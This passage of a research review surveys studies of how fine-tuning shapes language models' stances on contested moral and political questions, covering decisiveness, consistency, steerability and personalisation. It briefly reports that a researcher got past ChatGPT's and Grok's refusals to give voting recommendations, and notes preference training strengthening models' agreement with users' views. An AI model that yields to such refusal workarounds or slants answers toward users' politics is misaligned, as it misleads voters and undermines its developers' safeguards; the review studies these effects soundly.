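Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured decisiveness on value questions directly in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They wrote 687 scenarios with an obvious right choice, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They asked 28 models to choose between two actions in each. For the ambiguous scenarios, they used six versions of the question, varying the format and the order of the options so that they wouldn't mistake a preference for "option A" for a moral view. They drew ten answers to each version.

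Most models chose the obvious action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude, were more decisive in the ambiguous scenarios, with splits of about 80/20 on average. GPT-4, the two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 tended to choose the same actions. For instance, all four strongly preferred refusing to assist in the mother's suicide.

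Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences made seven of their 28 models decisive. Their data can't confirm this, because all 28 were fine-tuned in some way and the decisive ones were also among the largest in their families. One of the seven, Google's Flan-T5-XL, had been fine-tuned only on academic tasks, so preference training isn't necessary to make a model decisive.

Newer models are more decisive still. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 fine-tuned models. For 19 of the models, the median probability of breaking the moral rule at stake was below 50%, and newer releases from most developers kept to the rules more firmly than older ones. Closed models such as GPT and Claude gave probabilities between 40% and 60% in only 6% of scenarios, compared with 14% for open models.

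A group of 132 people also answered questions about 20 of the scenarios, so the models can be compared with a human population. People's choices split 70/30 or more evenly in 60% of these scenarios. For the GPT models and the Claude 4.5 models, the figure was at most 20%. The average difference between the probability a model gave to a choice and the share of people who made that choice was 0.41 for GPT-5.1, 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.26 for the older Claude 3 Haiku.

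Answering 50/50 on every scenario would have matched people's responses more closely than GPT-5.1 did. That answer is off by at most 0.2 in the 60% of scenarios where people were fairly evenly split, and by at most 0.5 in the rest, so its average distance can't exceed 0.32. Overconfidence explains only part of GPT-5.1's larger distance. People chose to break the rule somewhat more than half the time, while GPT-5.1 usually kept to it, so the model often favored the opposite choice and was also more certain than people were. The comparison used only twenty scenarios, and participants were told to answer from immediate intuition.

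Three of the 22 models were built on the same base model, Mistral 7B, so comparing them is a rough test of preference fine-tuning. Zephyr, which went through SFT and then DPO, was 0.33 from the human answers on average. OpenHermes, which had only SFT, was 0.26 away, as was Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. Zephyr's larger distance is consistent with DPO making a model overconfident, but the models also learned from different demonstrations, which could explain the gap.

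*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' verdicts with people's on 1,618 real personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, along with about 52,000 verdicts from other users. The models came close to the human verdicts when people nearly all agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts was off by about 34 percentage points, which corresponds to a split of roughly 84/16 instead of 50/50. These models usually leaned toward "acceptable".

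Any decisive model would produce this pattern. A model that always sides with the majority has a distance of zero when people are unanimous and 0.5 when they are evenly split, even if it understands both kinds of dilemma equally well. The result shows how one-sided the models' verdicts are, but not that the models reason worse about divisive dilemmas. The models also judged versions of the posts that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to disguise their origin, while the Reddit users judged the originals.

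Russo and colleagues reduced the mismatch without retraining. For each answer, their method draws a set of values at random, in proportion to how often people cite them on that topic, and instructs the model to reason from those values. They report a 64% improvement in alignment with human judgments. Because the method restores disagreement through the prompt, it needs human explanations for similar questions.

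*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) similarly reports that, when allocating donated kidneys, models can look well aligned with people in clear cases but differ sharply from them in contested ones.

### How far the factual results carry over

The studies of factual questions also apply to the factual claims in an answer on a contested question. An assistant that asserts that rent caps always reduce construction can be overconfident in the ordinary sense, and the MMLU results give good reason to expect that fine-tuning makes such overconfidence more common.

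Calibration errors measured on MMLU are much less informative about stances on contested questions. Whether cities should cap rents, for example, has no answer key against which to measure a model's confidence. The bias that Leng and colleagues found could well carry over to such questions, since a reward model can prefer confident wording regardless of quality even when there is no right answer. Their remedies would carry over less well, because they tie stated confidence to an answer's reward. On a contested question, that reward reflects what raters liked, so a model trained this way would learn to sound sure of popular answers.

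Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a less likely cause of overconfident stances, because it never rewards a stance directly and, when used alone, hardly reduced the variety of Olmo 3's answers.

Some direct evidence suggests that preference fine-tuning makes models more certain about opinions. For example, the feedback-trained OpenAI model that Santurkar and colleagues tested gave near-certain survey answers, and confidence jumped after DPO in the experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, though chance may explain part of that jump. Together with the results on moral dilemmas, this makes it likely that many fine-tuned models are more one-sided than the public when they have to choose, and that preference fine-tuning contributes to this.

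However, all of these tests required the model to choose an answer. Scherrer and colleagues even added an instruction telling models not to reply that they cannot answer moral questions. In ordinary conversation, the same model may hedge, leaving users with too little commitment rather than too much. The one-sidedness matters most where software needs a definite answer, as when a model moderates posts, grades essays or stands in for survey respondents.

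## Whether answers change with topic, wording and user

Someone who asks a chatbot whether cities should cap rents, and later asks again in other words, would expect the same stance both times. A model's stance is unstable if it changes when nothing relevant to the question has changed. A typo, a synonym or a new order of answer options is irrelevant to rent caps, so it shouldn't change the stance. A model is working properly if it responds to relevant changes, such as new evidence or a request to argue the landlords' case.

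Some changes are harder to classify. For example, a user's income is relevant to which candidate's tax plan would leave that user better off, but not to what the plans contain. Answers can also differ when the prompt is identical, because models generate text partly at random. This is variety rather than instability. In the rent-cap example, imaginary model A is varied but stable because its answers split evenly under every wording, while imaginary model C is unstable because its stance flips with the wording.

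### Consistency within a topic

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared base models, fine-tuned models and people. They had GPT-4 list controversial and uncontroversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, write roughly four questions on each topic, and reword every question about five times. The dataset has 3,793 questions on 180 topics, counting each wording separately, or 8,005 questions on 335 topics with translations included.

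The researchers measured consistency in four ways: over rewordings of one question, over different questions on one topic, between multiple choice and a written paragraph of arguments, and between languages. For the multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability a model gave to the supporting and the opposing option. They then measured how far these probabilities lay from a central distribution Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

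$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The average over prompts is 0 when the model gives the same probabilities for every prompt. Moore and colleagues put the maximum for two options at about 0.46, which matches the square root of the formula's maximum. The published scores are therefore evidently square roots, and the relative differences between models would be larger without the square root. The table shows inconsistency across different questions on the same US topic.

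| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 84 people | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The fine-tuned Llama 3 was about 60% more inconsistent than its base version on average, and its inconsistency varied much more between topics. Its inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while the base model's scores were about 0.2 and 0.1. People's inconsistency varied between topics in a similar way.

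But a high score on a topic doesn't always mean that a model's answers are unstable. Two of the five euthanasia questions ask whether legalisation could lead to a slippery slope or to misuse, and the other three ask whether euthanasia is acceptable, should be legal, and is a matter of individual right. A person can accept both warnings and still firmly support legalisation. A model that held this coherent position with complete certainty would score about 0.45, almost the maximum. On women's rights, "yes" is the supportive answer to all four questions, and none mentions a drawback. The choice of questions therefore explains some of the difference between topics, but not the difference between Llama 3 and its base model, which answered the same questions.

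Rewording a question tests instability more directly, and there the effect of fine-tuning is less uniform. Moore and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were less consistent than their base versions, except for Llama 3. Their text describes Llama 3 as 33% "less paraphrase consistent" than its base model, but this must mean 33% less *inconsistent*, because the sentence contrasts it with the other models and a figure caption also names it as the exception. Fine-tuning therefore made Llama 3's answers steadier when only the wording changed.

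The finding that large models are at least as consistent as people may also partly reflect how consistency was measured. People answered only yes or no, so every change of mind counted in full, while a model could shift its probabilities slightly, which counted as a smaller change. The gap between people and models narrowed when the researchers switched to a measure that ignores partial shifts.

Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across questions on uncontroversial topics, but GPT-4o was only 17% more consistent. GPT-4 labeled the topics as controversial or uncontroversial. Human annotators found 79% of the "controversial" US topics controversial, but also 55% of the "uncontroversial" ones, so the comparison is between more and less disputed topics.

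Changing the format or the language had smaller or less regular effects. Most models were somewhat less consistent in written arguments than in multiple choice, but Llama 2 was more consistent. All the models, including the Chinese model Yi, were most consistent in English on US topics.

### Typos and loaded questions

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether nine models, including three sizes of Llama 2 in base and chat versions, react to changes of wording as people do. They took questions from Pew surveys and drew 50 answers to each version. Some versions had loaded wording of a kind known to sway people, such as "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now". Others had random typos, swapped letters or scrambled words, which don't affect people's answers.

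The chat models reacted more than the base models to the meaningless changes. In 29 settings, both the base and chat versions of a model changed significantly. The chat version changed more in 23 of these, and its effect was 81% larger on average. These figures leave out settings where only one version reacted, so they don't measure the full difference.

Fine-tuning made Llama 2 more sensitive to typos but less sensitive to loaded wording. The base models were more likely to change their answers when a question invited agreement or replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden". Both changes made Llama 2 less like a human respondent, but only the resistance to loaded wording is an improvement for a chatbot.

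### Value conflicts and pressure

The models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have directly replicated Moore and colleagues' base-model comparison on newer ones. The closest recent work, *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), covers ten fine-tuned models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

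The researchers wrote 36 scenarios that set two values against each other. In one, a country can gain power over its region by building a dam that would cause drought downstream. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each answer expressed the values at stake, and the researchers calculated each value's priority relative to the others. They compared these priorities with the models' answers to a standard questionnaire about values. For all ten models, benevolence and tradition had higher priority in the scenarios than in the questionnaire, by 0.64 and 0.78 points on average. Conformity had lower priority for nine of them.

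This is weak evidence of instability, because the two tasks differ. In the questionnaire, the model compares a described person with its own operating principles, while in the scenarios it judges what somebody else should do. The same problem affects a further test, in which the models were told that delay would bring total failure and that no compromise was allowed. Security rose in priority in all ten models and hedonism fell, but an imminent disaster is a relevant reason to give security more weight.

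Zhang and colleagues also ran the pressure test on the base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows how much each value's relative priority changed. "Universalism" means concern for all people and for nature.

| Value | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |

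The base model's largest shifts nearly disappeared or became much smaller after fine-tuning, which is the opposite of the pattern Moore and colleagues found across topics. Another test fits their pattern better, because fine-tuning increased the contrast between values. When prompts invited criticism of a value, the fine-tuned model was harsher than the base model about power (−1.35 against −0.67, on a scale from −2 to +2) and more favourable to universalism (+0.58 against +0.15).

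Zhang and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because it covers only one pair of models. Both versions received the same prompts, which suit a model trained to follow instructions better than a base model that continues text, so some of the base model's large shifts may reflect poor answers rather than changed priorities.

### Whether fine-tuning causes the instability or exposes it

Moore and colleagues couldn't trace the inconsistency to its source because the developers of their models hadn't released the fine-tuning data. The inconsistency may partly reflect their score, which depends on certainty as well as stance. Model A would score 0 and model C would score the maximum, although each supports rent caps half the time overall. Someone who asked model A the same question twice would get opposing answers half the time. A base model can therefore score as consistent because its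 answers are evenly split.

Fine-tuning often makes a model more certain, and the added certainty alone can turn small differences between questions into opposite stances. Suppose fine-tuning raises the model's odds of a supportive answer to the tenth power, as optimisation at λ = 0.1 does to the odds among raters. The table shows two invented topics with two questions each.

| | Support before | Inconsistency before | Support after | Inconsistency after |
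|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers lean the same way | 60% and 75% | 0.06 | 98% and almost 100% | 0.04 |
| The answers lean opposite ways | 60% and 40% | 0.07 | 98% and 2% | 0.43 |

The topics look almost equally consistent before fine-tuning but differ greatly in consistency afterwards, even though the more likely answer to each question hasn't changed. Llama 3's scores follow this pattern, falling from 0.1 to 0 on women's rights and rising from 0.2 to 0.4 on euthanasia. Tjuatja and colleagues' findings are also compatible with it. The models they tested were unlikely to shift significantly when their answers were uncertain, whereas people with weak opinions are the most easily swayed by a question's wording.

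Greater certainty can't fully explain these results, because it should magnify reactions to loaded wording as well as to typos, and the Llama 2 chat models reacted less to loaded wording than the base models did. It also can't reverse the direction of a shift, as happened with hedonism and conformity in Qwen. Fine-tuning must also change which features of a prompt affect the answer. One possible reason is that scrambled words are fairly common in pre-training text but rare in the polished examples used for fine-tuning, though Tjuatja and colleagues didn't test this.

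Fine-tuning probably reveals most of the inconsistency between topics by strengthening leanings that the base model already had. It also seems to cause some instability of its own, at least in Llama 2. Whether fine-tuning reveals or causes the inconsistency matters less to a user, who may now get a firm "yes" or a firm "no" depending on a detail that used to change the odds only slightly. A good way to test which it does would be to track the most likely answer to each question, ignoring certainty, through every training stage of an open model such as Olmo 3.

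### Left-leaning on one test, neutral on another

Different tests can also give different results for the same model because they allow different answers. The Political Compass has four options for each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and none is neutral. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

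When Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction to pick an option, none of their ten fine-tuned models picked one every time. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked one, while a version of Mistral 7B did so most often, on 76% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the answers in which a model picked no option. The model argued both sides in 63 of them, argued one side in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. A model that argues both sides appears neutral if a study counts those answers, but may appear left-leaning if the study forces it to pick.

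The method of forcing also matters. The Llama 2 models complied with a firm instruction but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The two GPT-4 versions gave few or no valid answers under any of the four forcing prompts. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) criticises another artificial feature of one study, which put dozens of questions into one prompt. This can produce different answers from asking each question separately.

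Röttger and colleagues then varied the words that introduced each statement to GPT-3.5 and a version of Mistral 7B. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statements moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own map for 2020. Across ten introductions, GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 statements under some wordings and disagreed with them under others, and Mistral did so with 14.

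This result looks worse than what Moore and colleagues found, partly because Röttger and colleagues counted a contradiction even if only one of ten answers differed, while Moore and colleagues averaged over wordings. Mistral 7B is also a small model, whereas Moore and colleagues drew their conclusion from large ones.

In the last experiment, the models were asked to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. About two-thirds of the changes on economic statements moved the models to the right, and most of those on social statements moved them toward the libertarian side. But every change was from agreement to disagreement, so much of the shift may come from a tendency to agree with statements in multiple choice and dispute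 them in free text, whatever the statements' politics.

The direction of a model's lean is more stable than its strength. GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed on the libertarian left of the map under all ten introductions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Rozado in which models leaned the same way on various political questionnaires. But Rozado's study also forced the models to choose, so the agreement across questionnaires doesn't show what users see when a model is free to answer neutrally.

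The gap between forced and free answers persists in newer models. In the October 2026 test on the US midterms, GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of the answers that named a major-party candidate. According to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the model gave 1,437 answers about 479 races, of which 1,082 (75% of all answers) named a Democrat and 313 were refusals. In a follow-up without web search, where the prompt listed the candidates and their parties, Grok 4.7 refused on all three attempts in 441 races, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 43.

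The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the original question. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, also reports that Tapan Parikh, who led the research, used simple prompts to get around the apps' refusals and obtained largely similar recommendations. An ordinary voter is likely to see the refusals, while the forced answers matter more to a company that builds its own voting guide on the same model.

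### What ChatGPT remembers about the user

A chatbot's answers may also depend on the information it has about the user. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found that answers about the election varied with demographic details in the prompt. Users seldom state such details when they ask a question, but a chatbot with memory may have stored them from earlier conversations.

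The best evidence on this comes from *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. The center recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races during the last four days before the 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent each question to ChatGPT four times through the participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican) without being shown whether memory was on.

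Researchers asked ChatGPT each question twice under each memory setting, because its answers vary even when the setting stays the same. Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two answers without memory differed from each other. Memory also moved answers toward the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an open endorsement, so the slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised.

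These results are preliminary, and their description has already changed. The first version described answers with memory as 3% shorter and slightly less likely to cite government websites, as quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026). The version published nine days later reports no substantial differences in sources or tone.

Whether the slant counts as instability depends on the question. Someone who asks for voting advice may want ChatGPT to remember what they care about, but a Democrat and a Republican who ask where Ohio's Senate candidates stand on corporate corruption should get the same account. The headline averages combine both kinds of question. The averages may also understate how much ChatGPT adapts to its users, because it often has access to a person's name and approximate location even with memory off.

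The audit compares two settings of a finished product, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from fine-tuning. Preference training can strengthen a model's tendency to agree with users, which would produce a slant in this direction. A memory that only brings up issues the user has discussed before would also produce one. A shift of 0.1 points is too small for most readers to notice in one answer, but it could still matter over many conversations. Audits run through the developer interface, with no user history, would miss it.

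## Whether a fine-tuned model can still take another view

A chatbot that gives everyone the same stance on rent caps does less harm if users can ask for the landlords' case and get a good one. Developers count on this to some extent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, lets users and developers override some of the defaults because no default suits everyone. A one-sided default would still affect people who never think to ask for another view. If fine-tuning also weakens steerability, the model's ability to take another view on request, users who do ask may not get a faithful version of that view.

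### Training toward one side

Dierking and colleagues measured models' default stance and steerability separately while training them toward one side of a disagreement. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions from opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions, such as collectivism versus individualism. In one question about attitudes to uncertainty, the options are to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible.

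For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, 12 in all. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, RLHF on Llama, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. For testing, they held back every question about work or family and a third of the other questions.

Each copy then answered the held-back questions under three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt measured its default stance. A steering prompt described one side as a principle, with an instruction to follow it without exception. A recognition prompt described one side, and the model only had to pick which of the two actions matched it. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model succeeded for both sides.

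The table gives the SFT results for Llama 3.1 on CDEval, and for a smaller replication on political survey questions where most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans hold opposite views. The defaults start at 50% because the figures average over copies of the model trained in opposite directions.

| | CDEval: before | After SFT | After recognition training | Political survey: before | After SFT | After recognition training |
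|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% | 13% | 33% | 64% |

On CDEval, steerability fell to 27% within the first 48 of roughly 1,400 training updates. The effect spread to topics outside the training data. On questions about work and family, the final copies took the trained side 99% of the time and were steerable on only 1% of questions.

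The loss was much milder when the copies answered in their own words. A model judge rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the side in question. Llama's default score rose from 4.0 to 6.1 toward the trained side, although the training had used only multiple-choice questions. When Llama was told to argue for the opposite side, its score for that side fell from 6.3 before training to 5.1 after. The copies still leaned toward the side they were told to take, even though they almost never chose that side's option in multiple choice. The free-text result is more relevant to people talking to a chatbot.

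With DPO, the default became almost completely one-sided at every setting, but steerability depended on the KL coefficient. Steerability stayed above 80% at λ = 2 and fell below 25% at λ = 0.05. A model can therefore have a narrow default and still follow instructions to take the other side. However, optimisation at λ = 2 is much weaker than at the usual values of 0.01 to 0.1.

RLHF gave less regular results. The copies took the trained side on 52% of questions at λ = 0.2 and on 86–96% at λ = 0.02 or below. Multiple-choice steerability declined at every setting, and faster when λ was small. In free text, the loss of steerability depended on the length of training instead, and copies trained at λ = 0.1 ended up less steerable than those trained at λ = 0.001. The multiple-choice figures for RLHF are less reliable because, on average, the final copies assigned less than half of their probability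 to the two answer letters.

The models still defaulted to one side when the preference data contained some disagreement. When Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions, the most strongly optimised copies took the majority side 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous data. When 45% were reversed, they still took that side 70% of the time, as one would expect from a formula that exponentially enlarges small reward gaps.

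### Cannot or will not

A model told to answer from another view may fail because it can't tell which answer fits that view, or because it can tell but doesn't give it. Dierking and colleagues found mostly the first kind of failure. When a model became harder to steer, it usually also became worse at recognising the fitting answer, and on most questions where steering failed, the model failed to recognise that answer too. On a smaller set of questions, the model recognised the fitting answer but did not give it.

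They then trained the final Llama copies on recognition questions alone. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both rose above 90%, while most copies kept their trained default. The clearest exception was a copy trained toward short-term thinking, which afterwards took its trained side on only 35% of questions. Another copy wrote few usable free-text answers after this training.

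The quick recovery shows that the loss is easy to reverse in this setting, but it doesn't establish that the models had stopped understanding the other view. A model that guessed at random would pass about a quarter of the recognition questions, so a score of 11% suggests that the copies systematically favoured one option. SFT had taught them to choose that option on very similar questions. A copy that always picked that option, regardless of what the prompt asked, would fail both tests even if it understood both views. The free-text answers support this reading, since the copies could still argue for views whose matching option they failed to pick.

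The political survey results also weaken the case for a link between recognition and steerability, because SFT raised recognition from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Even before SFT, the model could follow both instructions on at least a third of the questions without passing the recognition test on them. Dierking and colleagues don't claim that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability, and they point out that the two kinds of prompt are worded so similarly that practice on one may help with the other.

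The researchers also don't present their fine-tuned copies as typical of commercial models. Each copy learned from one-sided multiple-choice data, with no examples of taking a requested perspective. A commercial model learns from many kinds of data at once, probably including requests to play a role or argue a case.

### Models trained in the ordinary way

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. It tested what it calls in-context steerability, a model's ability to use new information in the prompt to override what it would otherwise predict. In a typical task, the model is given some of one person's survey answers and predicts the next one.

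Fine-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base versions in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability that provided examples in the same way, fine-tuning improved accuracy more often than it reduced it, so the models had not become worse at using examples in general.

Accuracy often fell only slightly. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. The probabilities changed far more. The base Gemma assigned a person's actual answer a typical probability of about 22%, while the fine-tuned version assigned it less than 2%. Much of the damage is therefore overconfidence, which matters a lot to a researcher simulating survey respondents but less to a user who wants one essay from a stated point of view. The damage also varied between model families. Llama's typical probability fell only from about 21% to 17%.

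Commercial models respond strongly to an explicit political role. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven of these models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, a questionnaire of 70 political statements. The models answered once with no assigned role and once in each of 12 political roles, and the researchers repeated this ten times. The role explained 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while differences between the models explained less than 3%.

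The first two figures are high partly because the researchers chose roles that span the political map. But they would have been lower if any model had refused to change its answers, and none refused. In a hardline authoritarian role, the average score on a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty) fell from about 56 to about 6, and all seven models crossed the midpoint. Neutral answers fell from 38% with no role to 2% in a radical left-wing role.

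This is good evidence that ordinary post-training doesn't leave models stuck on one side the way Dierking and colleagues' copies were in multiple choice. However, the models had to pick an option, and the roles were in the system prompt, which a company building on the model controls but a chatbot's users normally don't.

Large movements also don't show that a model represents the requested view faithfully. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends comparing a model with real members of the group, before and after steering. Suppose 70% of a group supports rent caps and a model supports them half the time by default. If the model always supports them when told to answer as a group member, it has moved in the right direction, but its distance from the group has grown from 20 to 30 percentage points. Bućan and colleagues made no such comparison, so some of the movement they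 measured may be caricature.

Advice on personal problems is a useful test of whether a model adapts without an explicit instruction. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold et al., 2026) compared popular human replies to 1,280 Reddit posts with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model judge classified 46% of the human replies as supportive in a way that respects the person's own judgment; the rest included blunt challenges and practical instructions. The judge put 91–99.8% of each model's replies in the supportive category. In Olmo 3 7B, tested on a larger set of posts, the share of such replies rose from 27% in the base model to 70% after SFT and 78% after DPO, then fell to 74% in the final model.

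Kumar and colleagues fitted a probe to the final Olmo model's internal activity before it began to reply, to test whether that activity distinguished posts that called for a different kind of reply. When the human reply was a challenge, the probe identified this 75% of the time, but the model wrote a constructive challenge only 5% of the time. A probe using only the representations of the input words did nearly as well overall, so the information may come mostly from the posts' wording, and the model may not use it.

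Telling the model which approach to take helped only partly. The model made six attempts at each situation that called for a constructive challenge. With guidance, it produced at least one such challenge in 22% of these situations, about three times the rate without guidance. These are approaches to giving advice rather than stances on policy, but the result suggests that a model may agree to take another approach and still carry it out poorly.

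### Training that keeps other views available

Making a model's answers more varied is easier than making the additional answers good. Kumar and colleagues trained versions of Olmo to imitate the human replies, which restored human levels of variety. But replies that offered support often encouraged bad decisions, and those that offered a challenge were often cynical. People experienced in giving advice ranked each imitating model above the original in only about a quarter of comparisons.

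The best of the 13 training recipes used human replies only as a guide to the approach. The model wrote several replies, SFT trained it on the one whose approach was closest to the human reply, and GRPO then rewarded the quality of its advice. In 56% of comparisons, raters thought this version would help more in the longer term than the original. They were evenly split on which one the person would prefer immediately. They also judged its advice somewhat more likely to cause harm, although the model judges had predicted less harm.

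Sorensen and colleagues instead start from the base model and avoid conventional fine-tuning. They train it on sequences of answers from the same person or random process, so it learns both to spread its probability across possible answers at first and to adjust as it sees more of them. On new datasets, the resulting models matched a target distribution better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. They generally perform worse than conventionally fine-tuned models on general-ability tests, so they are better suited to simulating respondents than to serving as assistants.

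Dierking and colleagues keep preference fine-tuning but let the developer set the default mix of views. For a given prompt, let p(s) be the share of the model's answers that express view s, and q(s) the share the developer wants. Their objective adds a second penalty to the usual one, with its own weight μ:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)$$

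They prove that, compared with ordinary RLHF, the new optimum changes how often each view appears but not the relative probabilities of the answers within a view. If RLHF makes one essay for rent caps twice as likely as another, it remains twice as likely. The reason is that any departure from the RLHF optimum has a cost, which splits into one part for the frequencies of the views and another for the choice of answers within each view. The added penalty depends only on the frequencies, so changing the choice of answers would bring a cost and no benefit. The new frequencies are a compromise between those under RLHF and the target:

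$$p^*(s)\propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}$$

In the rent-cap example, RLHF at λ = 0.1 gives the balanced answer 97% of the time. If the developer's target is instead the raters' first choices, which were 40% pro, 40% con and 20% balanced, the balanced answer's share falls to 73% with μ = 0.1 and to 28% with μ = 1. With μ fixed, no view in the target disappears as λ approaches zero, although a view with a much lower reward may become very rare.

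Stance-distribution matching, the practical version of the method, departs from the theory. One model judge identifies the prompts that involve the chosen dimension, and another rates each sampled answer on a seven-point scale. Estimating the mix for every prompt would take too many samples, so the method pools the ratings over all relevant prompts. A model could meet a 50/50 target by always supporting rent caps and always opposing rent subsidies. Dierking and colleagues defend pooling by arguing that the overall mix is what matters in use, but under this pattern someone who asks only about rent caps would still get one side. The theorem doesn't cover this version, so it doesn't guarantee that the answers within each view stay the same.

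They tested it in two training runs on a Llama 3 8B model. Each run rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target mix of sides on another. In one run, the model went from taking the rewarded side 43% of the time to 97%. On the second dimension, deference to authority, the KL divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because the two dimensions overlapped, so the reward pushed the model away from the target.

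Much of the gain in the second run came from a drop in neutral answers from 24% to 14%, because the target gave them no weight. A developer who wanted balanced answers would have to include them in the target, and someone would have to choose the mix of stances. The runs also did not include a test of whether the models could still take a requested view, so there is so far evidence that stance-distribution matching broadens a model's default answers, but not that it restores lost steerability.

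## What this means for specifying a model's values

Before a developer can match a model's stances to a target mix, somebody has to choose the mix. Asking people which answers they prefer doesn't remove the need for that choice, because the stances that result from preference fine-tuning depend not only on what those people value but also on the demonstrations, the KL coefficient λ, the starting model and how training combines ratings from people who disagree.

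### From a model's stance to people's values

Suppose a fine-tuned model supports legalising assisted dying in 98% of its answers. This is poor evidence that people favour legalisation, according to the following argument.

1. A model's stance on a contested question depends on its raters' preferences, but also on the demonstrations, λ, the starting model and the set of answers that raters compared.
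2. Developers settle these other factors for reasons that have little to do with what people value on that question.
3. Ordinary differences in these factors can change the stance even if no rater changes their mind.
4. Nobody can work out the raters' preferences from the finished model's answers alone.
5. Raters' preferences between answers differ from the public's values.
6. Therefore, a fine-tuned model's stance is poor evidence of what people value.

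There is strong evidence that a stance has several causes. This evidence includes the contrast between WildChat and Alpaca, and the reward models that kept different leanings after training on identical preference data.

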